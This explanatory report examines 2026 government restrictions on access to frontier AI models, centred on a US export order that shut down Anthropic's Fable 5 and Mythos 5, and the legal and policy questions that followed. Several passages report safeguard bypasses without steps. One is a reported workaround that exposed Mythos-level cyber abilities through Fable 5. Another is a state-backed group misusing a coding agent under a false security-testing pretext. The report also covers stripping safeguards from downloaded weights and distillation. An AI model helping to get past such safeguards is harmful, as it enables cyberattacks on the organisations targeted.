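# Government restrictions on access to frontier AI models, and whether they change who can obtain comparable capabilities

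## What governments restrict, and what counts as comparable capability

Frontier AI models are the most capable models available at a given date. A few companies in the United States and China build them, and both governments have begun to decide who may use them. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two models made by the American developer Anthropic. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days (Rasser, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, 2026). In October, China proposed requiring licences to export the weights of its own companies' models.

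When one government closes off a top model, the people it shuts out can sometimes get something as good elsewhere. The restriction then mainly hurts the developer and its paying customers. In other cases the alternatives are months behind, and whether the delay matters depends on who is waiting and what they want the model for.

### Weights, hosted access and open-weight models

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run and alter the model. Most frontier developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell hosted access. Users send requests over the internet through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send the requests. A model is closed if the public can reach it only in this way, and open-weight if anyone can download its weights.

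The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey of AI risks, describes seven levels of access, from models that nobody outside the company can use, through app-only and API access, to releases that include the training data and code. Most models called "open source" are only open-weight, since their developers withhold the data and training code. For anyone trying to restrict a model, the important distinction is whether people can download it.

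*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access, lists what a developer can do while it hosts a model: monitor and limit its use, cut off abusers, update the safeguards, or withdraw the model. The developer can do none of this to a copy that someone has downloaded. The new holder can remove the safeguards, retrain the model for another purpose and pass it on without the developer's knowledge. Sites that store models for download, such as Hugging Face, can take a model down, and the *International AI Safety Report* counts that as a significant barrier to casual misusers, but anyone who saved a copy still has it. A government can therefore make a company switch off a hosted model within hours, but it cannot recall published weights.

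### What a state can restrict

The oldest controls are on chips. Since October 2022, the United States has limited sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Developers need these chips to train new models and to run existing ones for users, so a shortage slows both, though the effect may take years to appear.

*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) traces American policy from controls on chips to controls on weights, and then to controls on running models. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that put export controls on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect. Such controls have to apply before the weights are published. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam,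 2026) notes that developers lose control of weights once they are public, and that export controls then work only at particular chokepoints.

The June 2026 order went further and covered hosted access. A rule about weights alone would have missed almost every customer, because the weights of a hosted model never leave the company's servers. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes three things such an order might cover: the weights, particular dangerous outputs such as instructions for a cyberattack, or any use of the model. The shutdown was broad because it followed the third reading.

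Governments can also restrict access by nationality. American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, a "deemed export". A control on model weights would therefore apply to a company's own foreign researchers even if it affected no customers. Rozenshtein warns that it could lock out some of the staff needed to fix the flaw that worried the government. The June order covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Two weeks later, the Commerce Department exempted them for one of the two models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

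All of these measures try to stop capability from leaving a country, but a government can also try to keep foreign models out. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, describes an American debate over whether to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that sanctions are "on the table", while Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations have warned against broad restrictions on open models. Such an import limit narrows what people at home can lawfully use, but does not affect people elsewhere who have already downloaded the weights.

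### Five routes, and the rule of the best one

An outsider, meaning anyone whom a restriction shuts out, can try to obtain capability in five ways:

- **Hosted access** to any service that will still accept them, including a competitor's.
- **Downloaded weights**, which they run on their own or rented machines.
- **Training a model themselves**, which takes chips, money and skilled staff.
- **Distillation**, in which a "student" model learns by imitating the outputs of a stronger "teacher".
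- **Theft** of a closed model's weights.

Give each route a score for the best capability it yields to a particular outsider, and call the scores H, W, T, D and S in the order of the list. The outsider's reach is the highest of them:

reach = max(H, W, T, D, S)

A restriction's effect is how much it reduces the capabilities an actor can obtain. Closing one route to those capabilities therefore matters only if it was the actor's best route and the next best is materially worse.

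Take an invented software firm in a country with no frontier developer, and score models out of 100.

| Route | Before any restriction | One top hosted model closed | All foreign hosted models closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | 90 | 87 | none |
| Downloaded weights | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Own training | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Distillation | 75 | 73 | 68 |
| Theft | none | none | none |
| **Reach** | **90** | **87** | **80** |

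An order against the single best model lowers the firm's reach by 3 points, from 90 to 87, because the firm can switch to a competing service that scores 87. An order against every foreign hosted model lowers it by 10 points, to 80, because downloaded weights become the firm's best option. That order also makes distillation less effective, since the firm can copy only from open-weight teachers, but this doesn't change its reach. A chip embargo that halved the firm's own-training score from 40 to 20 wouldn't change it either. Whether the 10-point loss matters depends on the work. The firm can still offer a product that needs a model scoring 78, but not one that needs a model scoring 85.

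A restriction that has no effect by itself can still have one when combined with others, so judging restrictions one at a time can be misleading. Suppose the open-weight model in the table also scored 90. Closing hosted access alone would not reduce the capability the firm could obtain, and neither would blocking its downloads of the open-weight model alone, but doing both would leave it with only what it could distil or train.

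The scores in the table describe a single point in time. A firm that can reach only 80 this spring may be able to download a model that scores 90 by the autumn. One route can also raise the scores for another. A laboratory that distils from a closed model may publish the result, which then raises everyone else's download score.

Safety researchers already use a similar comparison for releases. The *International AI Safety Report* defines marginal risk as how far releasing a model increases risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. The best-route rule applies the same kind of comparison to withholding a model. The report warns that small increases in risk can add up to a large one, and the same applies to small reductions in the capability people can reach.

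The rule compares routes only by capability, but they also differ in price, privacy and who can see what the user is doing. A person who moves from a hosted model to an equally capable downloaded one keeps the same capability, but no company can monitor that person or cut them off. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that closing off open-weight models has a similar effect, sending users to foreign APIs and to compressed copies that circulate with little oversight. So a restriction that fails to reduce capability can still change how visible its use is, probably for the worse.

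### Four groups of outsiders

Laboratories in rival states, which in American policy mostly means Chinese companies, are the outsiders best able to train their own models. Hosted access is useful to them partly because they can train those models on the outputs, a process called distillation. Tech Policy Press mentions a single-source report that the June order arose partly from fear that a China-linked group had gained access to one of the Anthropic models and might distil it. Chips are the other constraint. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that American controls limit Chinese companies' computing power, but notes that the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek has still developed highly competitive open-weight models.

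Criminals and other attackers usually need only a model that can do a particular job and will not refuse or report them, so a weaker downloaded model may be more useful to them than a stronger hosted one. Some attackers use hosted models and lie about their purpose. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a 2025 campaign in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding agent against roughly thirty organisations by presenting the work as defensive security testing. A ban on foreign nationals will do little to stop such attackers unless the host can check who its users are.

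Allied governments and firms are in nearly the opposite position, because they mostly obey the law, which rules out theft and false accounts, and very few of them can afford to train a frontier model. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of leading-edge training grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year, and that two countries control about 90 per cent of the relevant computing power. Most allies therefore rely on hosted access, which a foreign government can withdraw, or on downloadable models, many of which are Chinese. Losing access could also weaken an ally's defences, because it may no longer have the model that finds holes in its networks, while attackers are unaffected.

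Ordinary foreign users include programmers, students and small companies, as well as foreign nationals living in the country that imposes the restriction. Most of them want everyday work done at an affordable price. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) observe in *Beyond DeepSeek* that users adopted DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models mainly because they were free to adapt, cheap to run and good enough for many purposes, rather than because they were the best at everything. By August 2026 the substitutes were stronger. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged the Chinese open-weight models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the same coding and agent tasks that had built Anthropic's revenue.

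One order can therefore have four different effects, and nothing guarantees that the largest falls on the group the government had in mind.

### Three meanings of "comparable"

People who argue about these restrictions often use "comparable" in different senses. It can mean equal to the current frontier, which keeps advancing. It can mean equal to the restricted model, but at a later date; the delay is called the lag. Or it can mean good enough for a given task, in which case the frontier may not matter.

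The June order shows how widely answers about comparable capability can differ. On 17 June 2026, five days into the shutdown, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compared models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined benchmark score. Fable 5, the more widely used of the two restricted models, scored 60, while the best open-weight model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51. By that measure, GLM-5.2 was not comparable to the frontier. In cybersecurity, testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

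The answer changes if outsiders can wait. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December. That means closed models first reached its level around the start of September, after Fable 5 came out. An outsider who lost access to Fable 5 could apparently download a model at least as good after a little under six months, though by then Anthropic was selling Fable 5.2.

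For some tasks, people did not have to wait for a comparable open-weight model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's testing body, tested GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6, a closed Anthropic model from February 2026, on a set of cybersecurity problems. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that on problems both models solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. Someone whose work consisted of problems like those could have lost access to Fable 5 in June with little effect on their work.

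Conversely, a model can match the frontier and still not be good enough for real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two top scorers on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the group's single scale of model capability.

A single score also hides differences between skills. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an ECI of 166 and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 an ECI of 164, but for software engineering Astra scores 164 and Fable 167. The best substitute for a restricted model may therefore be different for a programmer than for a mathematician.

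The right meaning of "comparable capability" depends on the restriction's purpose. Epoch AI found that the leading open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months in the first part of 2026. If a government wants to deny its rivals a capability permanently, a four-month lag means it has failed. But if it wants to give defenders time to repair their software before attackers have the same tools, four months could be most of the time it wanted.

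## The American order of June 2026 and the law behind it

The order against Anthropic lasted from 12 to 30 June 2026, and no court ruled on whether it was lawful. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes it as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The Commerce Department withdrew the order but maintained that it had the power to issue it, so the legal dispute matters for any later attempt to block access to hosted models.

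### From release to shutdown

On 2 June, President Trump issued an executive order that set up a voluntary arrangement for new frontier models. Developers could show the government a model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access (S&P Global, 2026). The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" (quoted in Spencer Fane, *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*, 2026). Spencer Fane is a law firm that represented a customer suing over the shutdown, so its commentary comes from one side of the dispute.

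Anthropic released Fable 5 a week later, on 9 June. It is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, but it carries safeguards against misuse, especially in cybersecurity, some of which Mythos 5 lacks. Anyone could use Fable 5, while Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to a limited group. A person close to the company told Reuters that officials had helped test Fable 5 before its release and had approved it, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

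Researchers at Amazon then reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to the administration, Amazon raised the matter with officials and Anthropic failed to take it seriously (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026).

Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. Its main demand, quoted in a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times (2026), was that "until further notice" Anthropic apply for a licence before any export, re-export or transfer of either model, including releases to foreign nationals inside the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance. Spencer Fane says Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply.

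Anthropic switched both models off for all customers that day and left its older ones running. American citizens and permanent residents could lawfully have kept using Fable 5, but the company had no quick way to identify them. Checking people at login would not have been enough because, as Greenberg Traurig points out, many people reach a model through their employer's internal tools or through software agents that call the API. The developer then sees a request from a company's software and may know nothing about the person behind it.

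### Two accounts of the reason

The administration explained its reasons piecemeal, in the letter, through unnamed officials, and a month later in testimony to Congress by Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). One senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic gave its version on the evening of the shutdown in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

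| Point in dispute | The administration | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| The danger | Military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models (Dawn) | The letter gave no specifics. The company understood the concern to be a reported way around Fable 5's safeguards |
| The evidence | The government made its own evaluation of the risk of spreading the model (S&P Global) | Officials offered only verbal evidence. The reported method found minor, already known flaws that other public models also find |
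| The safeguards | Anthropic responded poorly when others raised concerns (Axios) | Government, British and private testers spent thousands of hours on them, and none found a method that defeated them broadly |
| The procedure | A letter of this kind needs no review by other departments (S&P Global) | The government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute |

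The two sides were partly arguing about different things. Anthropic judged the reported method by what it had produced, and said OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do the same. Officials were worried about what a foreign intelligence service could do with the whole model if its safeguards failed, and a few minor flaws were little evidence of that. Fable 5 is Mythos 5 with extra safeguards, so anyone who got past all of them would have something close to the model Anthropic had chosen not to sell to the public.

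On the narrower question, the public evidence favours Anthropic, though most of it comes from the company itself. Spencer Fane reports that Anthropic's tests reproduced the results with GPT-5.5 and with its own older Opus 4.8. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter supporting the company's position. On the wider question, the government has offered only an assertion. Kessler told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and that the Commerce Department assesses such risks at CAISI, its model-testing centre. He did not describe what the testers had found.

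If Anthropic was right about GPT-5.5, the order removed one source of a capability that, for that kind of work, was still available elsewhere. Four members of the House, two from each party, raised the point with Lutnick on 18 June in a letter that Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability, and whether the department had tested all of them against one standard.

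Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the American military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Some observers therefore suspected that officials had singled it out for political reasons. Dean Ball, a former AI policy adviser in the Trump administration, could not tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery", according to a column by the law firm Steptoe.

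### How the government lifted the order

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after the shutdown. On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter removing the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but only for organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. He called these organisations "trusted partners" in the letter, quoted in Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026). Anthropic described them as American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 stayed under the original restriction.

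The government first restored access to the version with fewer safeguards. That makes sense if the aim was to control who used the model, because officials could vet a short list of organisations but not the general public.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on similar terms at about the same time. According to Steptoe, about 20 organisations approved by the White House received the top version, GPT-5.6 Sol. Outsiders could not see the list or apply to join it. Mayer Brown quotes a developer's announcement of 26 June, evidently OpenAI's, which calls the limited release a "short-term step" taken at the government's request and says wider availability will follow in "the coming weeks". OpenAI also said it did not believe "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default".

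Anthropic was under an order, while OpenAI had agreed to a request. This made little difference to a company left off the lists, but it mattered more legally. Anthropic's customers could challenge an order in court. OpenAI's customers would have had more trouble, because the company had formally made its own decision about when to release a product.

On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 worldwide the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce". Lutnick's third letter records Anthropic's commitments to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity to the government.

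According to Spencer Fane's summary, Anthropic said it had trained an improved filter that blocked the reported method in more than 99 per cent of cases, and that CAISI had tested the safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic also said it would give the government access to new frontier models before release, quickly share information about ways around safeguards, and set aside computing power for joint research. It was working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for rating how serious such methods are. No agreed scale existed, and the June dispute had been partly about how serious the reported method was.

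None of the commitments made public requires Anthropic to check users' nationality. The government had justified the licence requirement by citing foreign military intelligence, but it accepted better safeguards and closer cooperation as the remedy. Foreign nationals could use Fable 5 again on the same terms as Americans.

Lutnick also reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or if Anthropic failed to keep its commitments. Spencer Fane objects that the letter sets no criteria for doing so and provides no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

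### The legal mechanism

American controls on exports of civilian technology with military uses rest mainly on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations. An exporter usually checks these published rules to find out whether a product needs a licence for a given destination.

BIS can also send one company a private "is informed" letter saying that a certain kind of transaction now needs a licence. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, published by Just Security, explains that the Commerce Department has used such letters fairly often for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Those letters concern particular buyers, and broader public rules often follow. The letters are also quick to issue. The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence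 applications, but Kessler told Congress that they do not have to sign off on an "is informed" letter.

The letter is only a way of giving notice, so Lutnick also needed a legal ground for requiring a licence, and he cited two. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to a "military-intelligence end use" or "end user" in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Section 4817(b)(1) of the act lets the department place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the second power before.

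The deemed-export rule, section 734.13(b) of the regulations, extended the order to foreign nationals inside the United States. Permanent residents do not count as foreign persons. A Canadian engineer with a green card could therefore have kept using Fable 5 if Anthropic had been able to identify her, but a colleague on a temporary work visa could not have.

Each ground fits the order badly in at least one respect. Section 744.22 concerns military-intelligence users tied to a short list of countries, but Lutnick applied it to every foreign person. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but knows of no precedent for imposing a worldwide licence requirement on that basis.

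The four House members asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that, in their reading, section 4817 requires before officials can identify a technology as "emerging". Kessler later confirmed that no interagency review had taken place and said the law did not require one. He compared "is informed" letters with ordinary licence applications, but the House members were asking about a separate requirement in section 4817, which his explanation does not address.

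Both grounds also depend on the model being something export law can control. The regulations define controlled "technology" as information required to develop, produce or use another item. According to Mayer Brown, Lutnick did not identify that item, and the department had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The definition has included the word "models" since at least 1996, but the word does not refer to AI.

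### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Suppose a programmer in Toronto sends Fable 5 a question and gets an answer. The model's weights stay on a server in the United States, and only text crosses the border. To call this an export of the model, the government has to treat using the model as transferring it.

BIS had taken the opposite view in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, concluding that remote access to cloud software is not an export if the provider hands over no technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that companies rely on those opinions, which were still on the BIS website during the dispute.

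Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds similar reasoning in a 2016 BIS rule. The bureau explained that a "release" of technology has to reveal something about it. A brief look at an item does not necessarily do that, and neither does merely potential access. A user of Fable 5 sees none of its weights, architecture or source code.

The government's best reply is that access to a model may gradually give away what its weights contain, if a rival can copy much of the model's ability by asking it enough questions, a process called distillation. Anthropic has itself accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of distilling its models. The *Harvard Law Review* essay predicts that the Commerce Department will use this argument.

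The essay answers by comparing models to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run object code, a version that is very hard to read. Giving source code to a foreign person in the United States is a deemed export, but the regulations expressly exclude object code. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, slowly and imperfectly, but the law does not treat handing over the object code as a release of the source. The essay concludes that the possibility of distillation should not make access to a model a release either.

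The comparison is persuasive for foreign nationals inside the United States, because the exclusion concerns deemed exports. It is weaker for the programmer in Toronto, because there the government would rely on the ordinary meaning of export, which is sending something out of the country. But the provider has sent the programmer only the output of a program running elsewhere, not even the object code.

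The distillation argument also does not justify the full scope of the order. A laboratory has to collect answers on a large scale before it can train a competitive model on them, so the argument might justify requiring a licence for customers who send millions of suspicious requests. But it is a poor reason to require one for a student who wants help with an essay.

Another theory treats the models' answers as the export. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested that an output might count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to develop a controlled item. This avoids the problem of release, since the user plainly receives the answer. Lutnick's letter did not take that approach. It named the two models without identifying any dangerous outputs, and it restricted access before anyone had asked a question.

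The government had a much better case on the weights. An employee who works directly with them has access to the technology itself, which according to the essay probably counts as a release. The legal basis for the order was therefore strongest for some of Anthropic's foreign staff. Yet they were among the first people Lutnick exempted, in the letter of 26 June.

Other laws were not clearly better options for the government. It could have put the models on the regulations' public list of controlled items, but it had dropped the entry for model weights along with the Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025. The Treasury already uses sanctions law to restrict Russia's access to some cloud services, but that law exempts "informational materials", which might include a model's answers.

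If remote use of a model is an export, the same reasoning could apply beyond the two models to many cloud services that foreigners use, including security tools that look for software flaws. It could also apply to American companies whose foreign employees maintain AI systems. Mayer Brown sees a narrower reading as well, in which BIS was concerned only with models that can produce offensive cyber tools. The letter does not make clear which reading is right.

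### The bill and the lawsuit

Congress was already considering a bill that would give the Commerce Department much of the power it claimed in June. The *Remote Access Security Act* would add "remote access" to the activities that the Export Control Reform Act covers. The bill defines this as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from a different location, if the Commerce Secretary determines that the use could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy. That definition would cover the programmer in Toronto, and also a foreign visitor in Boston using a server in Virginia.

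Critics of the June order treat the bill as evidence against the order, since Congress would not need to grant a power the department already had. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass laws to remove doubt about an existing power. The bill would also leave open one of the June questions, whether a model, or its weights, is an item subject to the act. The government would still have to show that it is, because the bill covers remote access only to items already subject to the act.

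It would require the Secretary to keep two congressional committees informed about planned regulations on remote access, including the risk they address and their economic effects. The committees could not veto the regulations. The duty applies to regulations, so it might not cover a private letter to a single company.

The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. Senator David McCormick had introduced a Senate version in December 2025. In August 2026, the House bill was still with the Senate Banking Committee, so the department had gained no new power over remote access.

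The lawsuit came from Legion LegalTech, a small American company in San Jose that makes software for lawyers and had built its platform on Anthropic's models. Some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. On 23 June, it asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the order and said it would also seek an injunction (Stanciuc, 2026, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*). In the complaint, Legion describes the harm to the company as "immediate, irreparable, and existential".

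Legion argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act, and that neither the act nor the regulations gave much support for treating access to a model as a release. It also argued that Fable 5 and its answers were informational materials. A ruling could have settled whether the government may use export law to restrict access to hosted models.

The company dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Other lawsuits could easily end the same way, because an order can do serious damage within days, while a court may need months to decide whether it is legal. If the government withdraws the order first, the customer has much less reason to keep paying lawyers. Anthropic complied with the order and negotiated.

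### What replaced the order

The government fell back on the voluntary arrangement in the executive order of 2 June. That order provided for early access for officials and trusted partners, and gave national security and cybersecurity agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for testing models' cyber abilities and deciding which are "covered frontier models".

The published terms don't let officials forbid a release or exclude a class of users, but the arrangement does give them a say in who gets a model first. GPT-5.6 showed how that can work, as OpenAI accepted a list of approved organisations with no public sign that the government had threatened to require a licence.

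The government can also pressure a company that refuses. In July, Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler what would make the next developer come forward voluntarily. According to S&P Global, Kessler answered that the bureau had "tools at our disposal" for restricting models whose developers bypassed the executive order's process, and that the industry now knew this. His answer made the June order a warning to other developers. Participation is still voluntary in law, but a company that declines has reason to fear a letter like the one Anthropic received, however doubtful its legal basis.

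Members of both parties objected to this approach. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that officials were making major policy through private letters instead of public rules that apply to everyone. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler said he expected more rules on frontier models but did not think that more regulation "equates to more national security".

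Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish a control under 0Y521, a temporary category in its list of controlled items, with technical thresholds that apply to every developer. Companies would then know in advance which models the rules covered, but the objection that using a hosted model is not an export would still apply.

On 29 September, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the law firm Arnold & Porter describes in *What's In A Name?* (2026) as a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These terms concern how companies manage risk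 and give the government no power to decide who may use a model.

Neither the review process nor the reported terms of the accord give the government formal control over access, but it can still ask a developer to limit a release, as it did with GPT-5.6, and threaten an export order if the developer refuses. This influence applies to American companies that want to stay on good terms with Washington, but not to a foreign developer that publishes its weights.

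## The view that restriction keeps dangerous capability from rivals

Supporters of restriction argue that a few American companies hold the most dangerous AI capabilities, so the government can keep those capabilities from hostile militaries, intelligence services and criminals, as it does with weapons technology. The government's influence over American developers would be enough if hostile users couldn't get comparable capabilities elsewhere. Supporters think this is roughly true, or that the government can make it true.

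The argument needs four conditions to hold at once:

- American models are well ahead of anything rivals can build.
- Nobody beyond the government's reach offers an equivalent, either as a service or for download.
- Thieves cannot get the weights.
- Developers can keep barred users off their hosted services.

An outsider will use whichever route works best, so the restriction can fail if any one of the four conditions fails. If each condition independently had an 80 per cent chance of holding, the chance of all four holding would be about 41 per cent.

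### Nonproliferation for rogue actors

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, makes the comparison with weapons in detail. Hendrycks directs the research group Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They fear that AI systems skilled in hacking or virology will make it much easier for small groups to cause a catastrophe. They note that great powers that distrusted one another still cooperated to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists, and they think the same shared interest applies to AI.

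Their plan would control advanced chips much as governments control enriched uranium. Few factories can make these chips, and training a frontier model takes thousands of them, so governments can license sales and track where the chips go. Developers would also have to guard their weights closely, because leaked weights are "irreversibly proliferated". For hosted models, the plan includes "know your customer" checks like those at banks, so that a developer would find out who a user was before letting a model help with dangerous work.

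*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, proposes restrictions meant to stop terrorists and rogue states, not China. It calls security that could keep out a superpower "implausible" and relies instead on deterrence, in which each superpower holds back from a bid for AI dominance because the other could sabotage it. The paper therefore supports identity checks on dangerous uses, but gives little support for trying to keep a model from Chinese intelligence permanently.

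### Denial aimed at China

American officials and members of Congress mostly have China in mind as the rival. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the best American AI chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". In July, President Trump's nominee to oversee export controls promised that the most advanced American technology would not serve adversaries' military ambitions, according to IANS's *Trump nominee vows tougher AI export controls* (2026).

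David Sacks, a Trump adviser, defended the June order against Anthropic by pointing out that the company had itself promoted Mythos as a "cyberweapon". He found it "difficult to fathom" how a way around the safeguards on such a model could be anything but serious (Newswav's *US Govt's export controls on Anthropic tied to safety fix*). But he and another official both described the restrictions as temporary. Sacks said the government had acted "reluctantly" and would lift the order once Anthropic fixed the flaw. The other official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own security, perhaps within weeks (Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026)).

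A month before the order hit its own models, Anthropic argued in *2028* (2026) for more lasting measures: tighter chip controls, restrictions on access to American models and penalties for distillation. The paper says that the Chinese military already uses DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support cyberattacks, and that a government controlling a newly capable model could deploy it within weeks. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had reached the level of Mythos Preview first, the CCP would have been the first to use a system that finds software flaws and combines them into attacks on its own. Anthropic competes with cheaper Chinese models, so it would gain commercially from much of this.

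### The lead and the missing equivalent

Supporters of restricting access usually say the United States leads China by months. Yusuf Mahmood, AI policy director at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, told Congress that China was about seven months behind (Mahmood, *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, 2026). Sacks said in June that the lead was six to nine months (Axios, *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, 2026). Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, has said that foreign companies that copy American models do not reproduce those models' full capabilities (Washington Examiner, *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*, 2026).

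A seven-month lead keeps capabilities from a rival only briefly, so Anthropic bases its case on a larger lead that the United States does not yet have. It thinks that if the United States closed the gaps in its controls, it could be 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028, and China would not match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030.

The case that nobody else offered an equivalent to Mythos was strongest in the first half of 2026. Anthropic had released Mythos Preview only to selected partners, and in June Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described Mythos as the most dangerous model for cyberattacks, with OpenAI close behind. Lawrence says that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave users of Fable 5 the full cyber abilities of Mythos 5. If so, the workaround exposed much more than the minor results that Anthropic said other public models could match.

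By November, some leading supporters of denial had accepted much of this argument. Moolenaar's committee wrote a report with the House Homeland Security Committee, and in the foreword the two chairmen describe an open-weight model from Zhipu, the Chinese company also known as Z.ai. In September, an American developer had found that Zhipu's model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, five months after Anthropic judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. The chairmen conclude that the assumption of a safe six-month lead "no longer holds" in cybersecurity. Zhipu was already on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology, but this had not stopped it from developing the model.

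The report also recommends building an American alternative to cheap Chinese models, because it found that the United States lacks a competitive open-weight model. An American alternative could win back American customers, but if it were also open-weight, Chinese laboratories and criminals could download it.

Even a large lead would not determine how much harm a rival can do. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) found that Chinese systems can already "contribute meaningfully to offensive cyber operations" and recommends judging them by what they can do as well as by how far behind they are.

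### Theft of the weights

A rival that stole a model's weights would have the whole model without paying to train it. *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* (Mahmood, 2026) cites an estimate that the largest training runs cost as much as $400 million in 2024, and costs have risen since.

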